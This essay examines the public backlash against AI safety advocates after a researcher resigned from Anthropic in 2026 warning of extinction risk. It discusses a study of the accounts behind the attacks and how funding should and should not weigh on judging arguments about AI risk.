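Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

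Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but none had found an audience like this one. In Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea the post would spread so widely, and attributes its spread to the fact that "fear sells" and to the public mood.

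On September 16, an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the message that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country," according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026). Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX." Supporters of the technology industry called safety advocates doomers, woke, or agents of OpenAI and Anthropic.

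Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out where these attacks came from. Writing for the newsletter Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine had been around for a long time, but posts using them jumped immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, or political groups tied to the industry, such as Leading the Future.

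Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and the accounts he studied were attacking people on his side of the dispute. He openly favors regulation and concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI.

Johnston's data show that people with a financial or political interest in the outcome did much of the posting. The data are weaker evidence that these people coordinated. Coxon's resignation was the biggest AI story of the month, so opponents of regulation would all have written about it at once even without coordinating. And because Johnston chose accounts that had promoted the attacks, his data can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He found some critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think fears about safety are industry hype.

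Some critics were sincere. The blogger Venkatesh Rao has had friends among effective altruists and the Rationalists for nearly 20 years. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) explains that he used to ignore the movement but now thinks it has become "too big and consequential" to ignore. His complaint about its power does not depend on anything Andreessen Horowitz posted.

### What funding can and can't show

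Funding is a good reason to look for bias. An investor in AI companies loses money if strict rules slow them down, and a researcher whose salary depends on a foundation's fear of extinction may be slow to notice that the fear is exaggerated. Funding also helps explain why some arguments reach more people than equally good ones, because it pays for staff, conferences and advertisements.

Money also affects who gets heard, which is easier to miss. A donor can hire researchers who already agree with him, and in ten years there will be many more published papers on his side of the question. Even if every one of those researchers is honest, a politician who counts the papers will get a false idea of how much experts agree.

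Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future systems will be able to do and whether people can control them, not on who the donors are. Adelstein made this point in defense of effective altruism when he said that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" the risk. The same reasoning applies to accelerationists. Andreessen may invest in technology because he believes it makes life better, and what he owns doesn't affect whether his manifesto is right that regulation has held back human ingenuity.

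In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, responds to the charge that AI safety serves the companies. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb." The second argument is strong in Altman's case, because the line about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal read to him in 2023 came from a blog post Altman wrote months before OpenAI's founding. So he didn't invent the fear to sell ChatGPT, though he could still have found it useful later.

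For the first argument, Alexander relies on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The grants are a reason to check how it chose the researchers, how many declined to answer and how it worded the questions, but they don't make the results less reliable if the survey passes those checks.
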